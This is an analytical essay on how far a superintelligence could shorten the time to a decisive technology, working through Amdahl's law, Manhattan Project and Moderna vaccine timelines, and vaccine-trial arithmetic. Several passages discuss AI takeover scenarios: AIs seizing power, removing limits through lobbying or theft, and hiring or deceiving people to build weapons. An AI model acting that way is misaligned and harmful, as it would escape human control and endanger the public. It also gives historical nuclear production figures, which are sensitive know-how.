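In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mostly about the dangers of AI, Amodei still thought that a century of scientific and economic progress would probably fit into a decade. He also repeated an earlier suggestion that the economy might grow by 10 to 20% a year. Ten years of such growth would make the economy 2.6 to 6.2 times as large. At 2% a year, that would take about 48 to 92 years, so his two forecasts are fairly consistent.

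By then he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. He added that many of the effects on society could take a few years longer, which fits his earlier view that limits outside AI would set the pace.

Amodei still thinks that such AIs would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to try. He imagines 50 million of them, taking ten mental actions for each one of ours, and suggests that they wouldn't need bodies because they could use existing robots or influence people. By Kokotajlo's reasoning about leads, new weapons could also be decisive if weapons development itself were ten times as fast.

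## The view that experiments and institutions would keep the pace slow

Amodei expects a capable AI to loosen many of the limits on its own work. Others think the main limits lie outside the AI, in companies, laws, habits and the need to try things out, and that improving the AI wouldn't remove them. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world a great deal. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the change will take decades, "not months or years".

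Narayanan and Kapoor also think superintelligence is either impossible or incoherent, depending on how one defines it. Their argument about speed doesn't depend on this premise. They mean it to hold even if AI research becomes arbitrarily fast, so it directly challenges people who expect a rapid takeoff to change the world rapidly.

### A speed limit at each stage

The argument separates three things that people often call progress. Invention produces a new method or ability, innovation turns it into something useful, and diffusion is its spread through society. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms widely adopting the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into two parts in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after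 their essay. People have to learn to use the tool, and then organisations and laws have to change around it.

Invention can be slow because researchers crowd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A flood of papers by AIs might therefore bring less progress than one would expect from their number, especially if the AIs all think alike. But a superintelligence that knew about this problem could assign some of its copies to unpopular ideas.

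Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is poor. AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until they had shown that the previous version worked. Some problems also appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, whose idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night in a car park it had rented for them in San Francisco.

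Suppose that testing has to grow from $n$ miles to $N$ miles, and that each round can safely be at most $g$ times as large as the one before. The number of further rounds is then

$$k = \frac{\ln(N/n)}{\ln g}.$$

Going from a thousand miles to a billion in tenfold steps takes six more rounds, however fast the designers think between them.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the size of $N$. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because their software learned so little from each mile, and that there is no obvious reason why future AIs could not learn more from their data than people do.

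This is a good answer about learning, but showing other people that a product is safe also takes data. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less often than once in $M$ miles, a tester who sees no failures needs about $3M$ miles. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a new kind of car would need about 300 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe. Even a car that drove superbly would need that many miles, unless regulators accepted some other kind of evidence. This requirement would not delay someone building a weapon in secret, who has no regulator to convince.

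Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on how slowly technology diffuses. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, they found mostly decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason newer methods had not spread. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Some institutions also resist change even when everyone can see the drawbacks of their current systems. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

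### Small contributions from a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson had a different reason for doubting that one AI project could get far ahead of the rest. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that most progress comes from many small improvements by different people and firms, who trade with and copy one another. A single project would have to produce more of these improvements than everyone else combined to outgrow the world. Hanson thinks change could still be fast, and has suggested that the whole economy might one day double every few weeks or months, but he expects the leading project to grow along with everyone else.

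Hanson's argument is strong against a project that tries to do everything itself but weaker against one that needs only a single weapon, because such a project can use the small improvements the rest of the economy has already made. The wartime bomb project, for example, bought steel, pumps and electricity from American industry.

In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that deliberate research accounts for a modest part of productivity growth. Much of the rest, they say, comes from investment in equipment, workers getting better at their jobs, and better management. They also think that research involves so many kinds of work that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs. Second Thoughts applies similar reasoning to AI research. Because that research needs computing power and data as well as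 talent, it argues, making the talent five times as productive would speed up progress by much less than five times.

Growth accounting, the economists' method of dividing growth among its sources, shows what follows from this. If output grows at a rate $g_Y$, then in the simplest version

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L,$$

where $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of equipment and labour, $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of equipment, and $g_A$ covers everything else, including research. Suppose that output grows by 2% a year and research contributes half a percentage point. If research alone began to contribute ten times as much, growth would rise to 6.5%, a little over three times the old rate. A small share therefore makes research less powerful without putting any ceiling on its effect. For a ceiling, one must also show that research stalls when equipment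 and other inputs don't keep up.

Neither version has much bearing on weapons. Economists measure growth by the value of what an economy produces, and the first atomic bombs would have added very little to that value. A narrow line of research could still decide a war even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of AI's economic value will come from.

### How this side reads the two famous cases

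On the slow view, the Manhattan Project was mainly an industrial effort. Physicists knew about nuclear fission by early 1939, and most of the work after that went into plants for making uranium and plutonium. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor similarly credit the partial success of nuclear arms control to the need for enriched uranium, which is hard to get around.

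Proponents of this view also argue that the year spent developing the COVID-19 vaccines followed decades of work on messenger RNA and earlier coronaviruses, so it is a poor guide to how long a technology without such groundwork would take.

These readings are right about what the projects needed, but both cases count against the claim that institutions set the pace, because frightened governments removed much of the institutional delay. The remaining delays came mostly from physical processes, such as building plants and running trials. At least in an emergency, factories and experiments are therefore a stronger reason to expect slow progress than institutions are.

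### Electricity and military power

War is a useful test because armies have strong reasons to adopt whatever works. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines how electricity changed warfare between the late nineteenth century and the Second World War. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits when people redesign other things around it. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor and owners rearranged the factory. As a result, the electric generator, which entered industry in the 1870s, did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

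Ding and Dafoe found similar delays in the armed forces. The table uses their dates, and the last column is the difference between them.

| Use of electricity | First introduced | In wide use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | 20 to 22 years |
| Electric firing of naval guns | early 1870s | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) | about 40 years |
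| Electrically powered army machine guns | 1950s | 1960s (United States) | about 10 years |

Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Counted from that demonstration, the lead time was 26 years for the British navy and 50 for the German air force. Some of the delay was institutional. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

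Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They warn that a single case supports only limited generalisation, that AI can act on its own in ways electricity could not, and that new technologies may now spread faster.

They compare electricity with the submarine, a technology with few uses. The American navy introduced what historians generally regard as the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. But those 13 years are almost the same as the 14 that radio took in the British navy. Much of the apparent contrast comes from timing electricity from the scientific principle and submarines from a working vessel. Electrically propelled submarines had already appeared in the mid-1880s.

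The study also shows how poorly people predicted which weapons would be decisive. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s predicted electric rays that would transform war, and Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. In the 1930s, rumours of a German death ray led Britain's Air Ministry to ask the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into building one. He thought it unlikely to work and turned to detecting aircraft by radio instead. Electricity mattered in war mostly through communications, radar and factory output. People who imagine a superintelligence's first weapon may be making the same mistake, although a superintelligence might choose better than they can.

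The history of electricity has rather little bearing on a single actor that doesn't need wide adoption. Ding and Dafoe class nuclear weapons, like submarines, as a narrow technology, so their theory of long delays doesn't cover the weapon that people most often cite. The theory would apply to a state that hoped to win by improving thousands of things at once, from supply lines to planning, because that takes trained people in every unit.

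However, even a narrow weapon may depend on a broad industry. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, the best of which matched any foreign ones, but it relied on Germany for engines and lost its supplier when war broke out.

In the First World War, British codebreakers read German diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war. This required very little adoption, since Britain did not have to spread a new technology through its army. It helped that Germany had come to depend on electrical communications, so a technology that has already spread can give a small group something to attack.

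### Actors who don't wait for society

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to buy an approved sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures often include harmless tasks like transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

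The dispute over doctors matters less than it seems because the *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and already use their own latest models. The AI Futures Project expects them to reach superintelligence and then use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. It thinks robots and factories would be harder but not insurmountable.

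Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI cannot remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. This is true, but an AI might remove some of them by acting on the world, for example through lobbying or theft. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without human help. Narayanan repeated this qualification in July 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* He says there that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement causes a sudden break.

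In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI carries out. Narayanan responded by warning against equating automated tasks with faster progress. He expects people will still be needed for the work between tasks that is too hard to specify well enough to hand over. He also wants people to stay involved so that they keep control of the process, and he suggests regulating any fully closed loop in which AI builds its own successors. Some of the slowness he predicts therefore depends on people following his recommendations, which a reckless government or a hostile AI could ignore.

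A more general reply is that slow diffusion through society doesn't limit an actor who bypasses society. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for deliberate harm, writing in their May 2026 essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They base their case for safety instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb attacks. They note that automatic tools have found computer security flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. But they concede that the first internet worms briefly upset the balance completely, and an attacker seeking a decisive advantage might need only a brief period.

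For biological weapons, proponents of this view point to the need to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that nobody has written down. These physical requirements would delay a lone attacker as well as a company, so they support the slow view better than the habits of hospitals do. However, an AI might hire or deceive people who already have the equipment and skills.

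The slow view therefore needs a lower limit on the time taken by the *quickest* route to a decisive technology, including routes that break the rules. Such a limit is hard to find. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), for example, finds no meaningful minimum for the time an AI would need to become superhuman, and regards days or weeks as plausible. It reaches this conclusion despite reviewing evidence that might seem to favour the slow view, namely that people become experts only where they get quick, clear feedback, so that weather forecasters and test pilots do well while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers do badly.

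Even a delay much shorter than decades could matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think that rival states can match the most advanced AI within months. If a rival project is six months behind the leader and every route to a decisive technology includes a year of unavoidable physical work, the rival will have its own superintelligence before the leader has that technology.

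## How much of past lead times was spent thinking

The time rivals would have to catch up depends on how much of a project is physical work rather than thinking. Dated records exist for both the Manhattan Project and COVID-19 vaccine development, so one can divide each project into intervals and examine what people did in each.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how much a job gains when only part of it gets faster. His law is

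$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Here $S$ is how many times faster the whole job becomes, $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, $1-p$, takes as long as before. This is the earlier formula for lead times, with $p$ in place of $f$, rearranged to give the compression factor.

Amdahl was thinking of computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his law to AI agents, and treats the work that is new enough to need human thought as the part that stays slow. For a superintelligence, the thinking speeds up instead, and the building and testing stay slow.

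About 346 weeks passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. If half of that time was spent thinking and thinking became instant, the project would still have taken 173 weeks, a twofold speedup. Finishing in four weeks would require a speedup of about 86 times. Even with instant thinking, that is possible only if no more than 1.2% of the original time went to work that doesn't speed up. If the AI thought 100 times faster than people, the thinking alone would take about three and a half weeks, leaving less than four days for everything else.

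Economists have a more forgiving version. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, the most research capacity that an economy could have with unlimited computing power is

$$\overline{R}(\alpha) = L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$ measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When $\sigma$ is zero, nothing can make up for a missing task, and the ceiling is the same as Amdahl's: automating half the tasks at most doubles capacity. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, automating half of them can quadruple it, and an 86-fold gain is possible with about 11% of tasks left to humans instead of 1.2%.

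But a single project whose steps must happen in sequence is closer to the case where $\sigma$ is zero. Slow steps might delay even AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds a coherent path to very rapid progress in software but no direct evidence on how much slow processes could delay it.

Extra processors can also do more work in the same time, which computer scientists call Gustafson's law. But, as with drugs developed in parallel, this doesn't make any one project finish sooner.

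### From fission to Hiroshima

The dates in the table come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history. The count starts on about 19 December 1938. The last column is a judgement about what took up most of each interval.

| Interval | Weeks | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission to the arrival of Britain's MAUD report in the United States (14 July 1941) | 134 | Thinking and institutional delay |
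| To President Roosevelt's approval of the bomb (19 January 1942) | 27 | Institutional delay |
| To the creation of the Army's Manhattan District (13 August 1942) | 29 | Experiment and institutional delay |
| To the first chain reaction, in Chicago (2 December 1942) | 16 | Experiment |
| To the start of the first reactor at Hanford, Washington (27 September 1944) | 95 | Production |
| To the Trinity test in New Mexico (16 July 1945) | 42 | Production and experiment |
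| To Hiroshima (6 August 1945) | 3 | Production |

The 134 weeks before the MAUD report are the hardest to assign. The bomb depended on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Physicists knew that a bomb would need a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal might blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. But nobody had enough enriched uranium to test whether uranium-235 would sustain a fast reaction.

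Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists in Britain, got around this by calculation in 1940 and 1941. The MAUD committee, which the British government had set up to study the bomb, built on their work and concluded that about ten kilograms would make an enormous explosion. As late as May 1941, an American review committee was still discussing only bombs that used slow neutrons. In this case good theory did replace an experiment, and many able people had missed it for two years.

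Some of the 134 weeks were spent on persuasion rather than thinking. Albert Einstein signed his letter warning Roosevelt about the bomb on 2 August 1939, but Roosevelt didn't hear its contents until 11 October. The government first spent money on the problem, $6,000, in February 1940. American officials had been in touch with the MAUD committee since the autumn of 1940, but they didn't commit themselves until they had seen its report. Officials hesitated partly because their own scientists couldn't tell them that a bomb would work, so this delay is hard to separate from the thinking.

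Experiments took time too. Enrico Fermi, who later led the Chicago experiment, had guessed that slow neutrons split the common isotope of uranium. A team at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota did not show until March 1940 that they split the rarer uranium-235 instead.

The later intervals look like production, but they cover work on two different bombs. The Chicago reaction, the Hanford reactor and the Trinity test were steps toward the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers broke ground on the first separation plant, Y-12, on 18 February 1943. The bombing of Hiroshima came 129 weeks later. A superintelligence that wanted only one working bomb could have skipped the plutonium work, but it would still have needed a plant like Y-12 or another source of enriched uranium.

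The Y-12 records also show that a production interval can include a lot of thinking. Construction soon moved faster than the engineers could draw blueprints, so for a time design was the bottleneck. The first set of separation tanks broke down in late 1943, partly because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited the magnets. At a second plant, K-25, the designers struggled into 1944 to make a corrosion-resistant membrane with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. A better engineer might have avoided some of these failures. But Gosling names shortages of electronic tubes, generators and other equipment as the most serious threat to Y-12's deadline, and a better engineer would still have had to wait for those.

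These uncertainties leave a wide but limited range for $p$. If half of the 134 weeks before the MAUD report was spent thinking, and none of the time afterwards was, then $p$ is about 19%, and instant thinking would have made the project 1.2 times as fast. If everything before the Chicago reaction counts as thinking, including the experiments and the politics, then $p$ is about 60%, and instant thinking would have made the project 2.5 times as fast, though it would still have taken 140 weeks.

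The people who had done the thinking underestimated those later stages. The MAUD committee expected in July 1941 that a bomb would take about two years, but it took four. The American committee that had overlooked fast neutrons came closer, because it thought a bomb was impossible before 1945.

### From a published sequence to an authorised vaccine

Moderna's vaccine has an even more exact record. Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020) gives the dates up to the first injection. *A Scoping Insight on Potential Prophylactics, Vaccines and Therapeutic Weaponry* gives the start and result of the large final trial (phase 3), and Mezher's *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine* (2020) gives the date of authorisation.

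| Interval | Days | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the virus's genetic sequence (11 January 2020) to the final design (13 January) | 2 | Thinking |
| To completion of the first batch (7 February) | 25 | Production |
| To shipment of the first trial doses (24 February) | 17 | Experiment |
| To the first injection (16 March) | 21 | Institutional delay |
| To the start of phase 3 (27 July) | 133 | Experiment |
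| To the first phase 3 result (16 November) | 112 | Experiment |
| To US emergency authorisation (18 December) | 32 | Institutional delay |

That makes 342 days. People often give 335, the time to the first American authorisation of any COVID-19 vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech's on 11 December. On either count, design took about 0.6% of the time. If Moderna's scientists had designed their vaccine instantly, it would have been available two days sooner, a compression factor of 1.006.

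Tests took up 262 of the 342 days, or 77%. Some of the labels are debatable. The 17 days before shipment went into checking the batch, which could equally be called the last stage of production. Much of the 21 days before the first injection presumably went into permissions and recruiting volunteers, but people also had to plan the trial, which is a kind of thinking. The 133 days before phase 3 included a trial of several doses and then, from 29 May, a larger one with 600 volunteers. Moderna also prepared its factories during this time.

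None of these choices changes the result much. Even if analysis and planning took up a quarter of the days between the first injection and the start of phase 3, thinking would rise to only about 10% of the total time, and faster thinking could speed up the whole process by a factor of at most about 1.1.

### The claim that the vaccine existed after two days

The two-day figure became famous through a magazine article, *We Had the Vaccine the Whole Time* (Wallace-Wells, 2020). Wallace-Wells pointed out that Moderna had designed its vaccine by 13 January, before most Americans had heard of the virus. He didn't go as far as those who conclude that nearly all of the remaining year was a policy choice. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he says he does not mean that Moderna should have released the vaccine in February or even in May.

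On 13 January 2020, Moderna had only a sequence on a computer. It had no doses until 7 February, and then only enough for early trials, the first of which was planned to enrol 45 people. Nobody knew whether the vaccine protected people until 16 November, when phase 3 results showed an efficacy of 94.5%. We can say Moderna had the vaccine in January only because we now know that its design worked. At the time, nobody could tell which candidate would succeed, and by May developers had more than 120 others in progress.

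The claim also leaves out the work that made a two-day design possible. In UCSF's *Stephen Hoge, MD ’03*, the president of Moderna says his team designed the vaccine in an hour, but he credits the achievement to "the two to three decades of work leading up to that moment". The biochemist Katalin Karikó was working on messenger RNA at the University of Pennsylvania 15 or 20 years earlier, when most scientists thought it was too difficult to be useful. Moderna then spent a decade and about two billion dollars on the technology, including the tiny bubbles of fat that carry the RNA into cells. Before designing the COVID-19 vaccine, it had tested its RNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials.

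The design was mostly ready. A coronavirus has spikes on its surface that change shape when it infects a cell, and a vaccine works better if the spike stays in its original shape. Researchers studying related viruses, including the one that causes the respiratory disease MERS, had already found two changes that hold the spike in that shape. Moderna's team made the same two changes to the new virus's spike. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), who helped to develop the vaccine, call this an "established immunogen design" in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Development Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*. An immunogen is the part of a vaccine that provokes the immune response.

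According to Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had planned a rehearsal to find out how quickly they could respond to a new virus. They agreed to start as soon as someone published the virus's genetic sequence. Moderna's previous record was ten months, for a Zika vaccine.

So the two days measure how much thinking was left to do in January 2020, and we can infer very little from them about how much the vaccine took altogether. Someone who expects quick results can't use them to show that invention is fast, because most of the invention had already happened. A sceptic also can't use them to show that thinking is a small part of inventing a vaccine, because the 0.6% leaves out all the thinking from earlier decades.

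It is hard to say how much of those decades a better mind could have saved. Most scientists dismissed messenger RNA for years, which looks like a mistake that better judgement could have avoided. But working out how to hold the spike in shape took more than judgement. MERS appeared only in 2012, and researchers then needed the virus's proteins and instruments that could image them atom by atom. The July 2026 review *Respiratory mucosal vaccines for emerging viruses* gives this earlier research on related viruses much of the credit for producing vaccines in under a year.

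### What better thinking could have removed

Amdahl's law takes the list of steps as given, but proponents of the fast view expect a better thinker to leave some steps out, for example by avoiding a design that was going to fail or persuading officials in a week instead of two years. Suppose that better thinking shrinks everything else by a factor $r$. The law then becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{p/s + (1-p)/r},$$

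and as thinking becomes instant, $S$ approaches $r/(1-p)$, which has no upper limit. To get from fission to Hiroshima in four weeks when half the time was thinking, $r$ would have to be about 43. The dispute is then about how large $r$ could be, and the records give some idea of where the savings could have come from.

In the vaccine's case, they would have come from testing. If someone had known in January 2020 that the vaccine was safe, how well it worked and what dose to give, and if everyone had trusted that knowledge, the 262 days of tests and 53 days of institutional delay could have disappeared. That would have left 27 days, a compression factor of almost 13, compared with 1.006 from faster design alone. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's emphasis on needing fewer experiments over just thinking faster.

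The trials never led Moderna to change the design, which helps their case. Human scientists had guessed right the first time but lacked the evidence to be sure. But the trials also helped settle the dose. The first volunteers received 25, 100 or 250 micrograms, and according to *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*, the phase 3 volunteers received 100. Predicting the right dose would have required a much better model of the human immune system than anyone had, and building that model might have taken many experiments.

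The developers of a vaccine would also have had to convince other people to trust it. Hoge recalls that doctors and scientists kept asking for more data, and he thinks people might have refused an earlier vaccine. A secret weapons project would avoid most of the delay caused by having to convince people.

The Manhattan Project offers more places where a better mind could have changed the path. Perhaps the most avoidable delay came before the discovery of fission, so the usual starting date leaves it out. Fermi split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and physicists spent more than four years trying to identify what he had made. Some scientists had noticed that the products behaved like lighter elements, which was the right clue.

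A physicist who did Peierls and Frisch's calculation right after December 1938, and also convinced a government, might have saved most of the 134 weeks before the MAUD report. The 27 weeks between that report and Roosevelt's approval were mostly reviews and meetings, so better evidence could have shortened those too. Some of the summer of 1942 might also have been saved. Roosevelt approved the Army's role in June, but the officer in charge put off buying the Tennessee site that the scientists wanted. General Leslie Groves took over in September and acted to obtain it within two days, which took decisiveness rather than great intelligence.

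Other avoidable delays fell inside the production years:

- Between the autumn of 1942 and July 1943, scientists twice raised their estimates of how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need. Groves decided to double the size of Y-12 in September 1943, nearly seven months after work on it had begun. With the right figure he could have planned the larger plant from the start. But the figure depended partly on measurements, which were giving inconsistent results.
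- In 1940 officials looked at a way of enriching uranium with hot and cold pipes, called liquid thermal diffusion, and turned it down. In April 1944 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using its slightly enriched product to feed the other plants. The new plant began work in March 1945. Anyone could have had this idea years earlier, although the plant also depended on steam from a power station that nobody had started building until mid-1943.
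- Los Alamos gave up its first design for a plutonium bomb in July 1944, because plutonium from a reactor gave off too many stray neutrons. A good theorist might have suspected this, but measuring the effect took samples from a reactor that started only in November 1943.

Adding these savings together would overstate the total, because many of the delays overlapped. For example, doubling Y-12 sooner would have helped less if the equipment for it had still been scarce.

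The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing it first, because the designers were sure that its simple mechanism would work. They weren't sure about the plutonium bomb, so they tested it at Trinity. A superintelligence might have been sure of both, but skipping Trinity would have saved very little time. The test took place only three weeks before Hiroshima and couldn't have happened until enough plutonium had been produced.

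Most of the remaining time was spent building and running the plants. Workers broke ground on the first Hanford reactor on 27 August 1943, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945, 75 weeks later. If a superintelligence in December 1938 had known exactly what to build and had persuaded everyone at once, but had built at the same pace as the Americans, it would have had its first plutonium after 75 weeks. That is about 4.6 times as fast as the human project reached Hiroshima, and the superintelligence would still have needed to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

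A superintelligence might have designed the postwar centrifuge at the outset and avoided the huge plants at Oak Ridge. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms, looked promising in 1940, but the Americans dropped them in November 1942 after vibration kept breaking the test machines. Engineers solved those problems after the war, and centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium. A superintelligence would still have had to manufacture the machines, and in 1942 engineers expected to need tens of thousands of them. Better centrifuges could have reduced that number, but four weeks would have been very little time to make them, install them and enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

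## Experiments that take a fixed time

However quickly a superintelligence thinks, it will have to wait for some experiments. Amodei puts the speed of the outside world first in his list of limits, but some waits can be shortened or avoided. A fixed wait takes the same time whatever money or talent a project has. Other waits shrink as a project grows. A vaccine trial, for example, finishes sooner if more people take part. Some waits disappear when researchers choose another method, such as a simulation. Most stages of past projects mixed these kinds of wait, so the length of a stage doesn't show how much of it was unavoidable.

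### Decay, growth and immunity

Making plutonium involves a wait that nobody can shorten. When ordinary uranium absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it soon becomes neptunium-239. Half of the remaining neptunium decays into plutonium every 2.4 days, so about 87% has become plutonium after a week and about 99% after 16 days.

The wait at Hanford was longer than that. According to Gosling, workers took the first irradiated uranium out of the reactor on 25 December 1944 and stored it for several weeks before extracting the plutonium. Freshly irradiated fuel contains dangerous substances such as iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately processed some fuel after only 16 days of cooling, when a quarter of the iodine remained, and a good deal of it drifted over the surrounding region. Much of the usual cooling time therefore protected workers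 and neighbours, and a builder who didn't care about them could have skipped it.

The time it takes to breed plutonium depends on the scale of production. A reactor makes roughly a gram a day for each megawatt of heat. One 250-megawatt Hanford reactor would need about 25 days to make the six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb, and three reactors would need about eight.

Living cells are harder to hurry with scale. If cells double every $T_d$, growing $n$ of them into $N$ takes

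$$t = T_d \log_2\frac{N}{n}.$$

Growing one cell into a trillion takes 40 doublings. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so it would take about 13 hours. Human cells in a dish typically need about a day per doubling, so they would take about 40 days. Starting with a thousand human cells would save only ten days, but finding a way to make the same product in bacteria would save more than a month.

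An immune response also takes time to develop. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review, reports that protection from Moderna's vaccine starts about ten days after the first dose and is greatest after the second. Another review, *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines*, gives antibody levels from Moderna's first trial. On day 29, volunteers who had received 250 micrograms had about five times the antibodies of those who had received 25, the smallest dose. But by day 57, four weeks after a second injection, the 25-microgram group had more antibodies than the 250-microgram group had on day 29, so a tenfold larger first dose had less effect than a second dose and four more weeks.

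### How long a vaccine trial takes

The large final trial of a vaccine depends mostly on scale. Researchers give half the participants the vaccine and half a placebo, then wait for enough people to fall ill to show a difference between the groups. They can estimate how long this will take with simple arithmetic:

$$\text{expected infections} = \text{participants} \times \text{infection rate} \times \text{time}.$$

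Moderna's 2020 trial plan, *A Phase 3, Randomized, Stratified, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy*, called for 30,000 participants and 151 cases of Covid-19. That many cases would give a 90% chance of detecting a vaccine that prevented 60% of cases. Moderna assumed that 0.75% of the placebo group would fall ill in six months and that about 15% of participants would not count towards the main analysis.

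That leaves 12,750 people in each group. At 0.125% a month, the placebo group would have about 16 cases a month. The vaccine group would have 40% as many, or about six, for a total of roughly 22. Reaching 151 cases would take about 6.8 months, or 206 days.

Moderna counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, which participants received 28 days after the first, so the count could not begin until day 42. The US regulator also wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second dose before it would consider emergency authorisation, so the safety data would not be ready until about day 88. The table shows how much time a larger trial could save if everyone joined on the same day.

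| Participants | Days of counting to reach 151 cases | Days from first dose to 151 cases | Days until safety data are also ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 206 | 248 | 248 |
| 300,000 | 21 | 63 | 88 |
| 3,000,000 | 2 | 44 | 88 |

A trial ten times as large would therefore finish 160 days sooner, making it 2.8 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as large would save no more time. About 134,000 participants would be enough to reach 151 cases by day 88. A larger trial can reveal rarer side effects, but not ones that take longer to appear.

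The assumption that everyone joins on the same day favours large trials. Moderna planned to spend three months enrolling its 30,000 volunteers. To enrol 300,000 in the same time, it would have needed about ten times as many clinics and staff, and 300,000 doses of a vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked.

Pfizer's *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study* describes a plan for a similar trial with 43,998 participants. It assumed that 1.3% of the placebo group would fall ill in a year and that a fifth of participants would be excluded from the count. The same arithmetic gives 160 cases in six months, close to the 164 that Pfizer wanted. But Pfizer gave its second dose after 21 days and began counting cases a week later, so its count started 28 days after the first dose, compared with 42 days for Moderna. At least a third of Moderna's delay therefore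 came from choices about the schedule rather than a biological limit on all vaccines of this kind.

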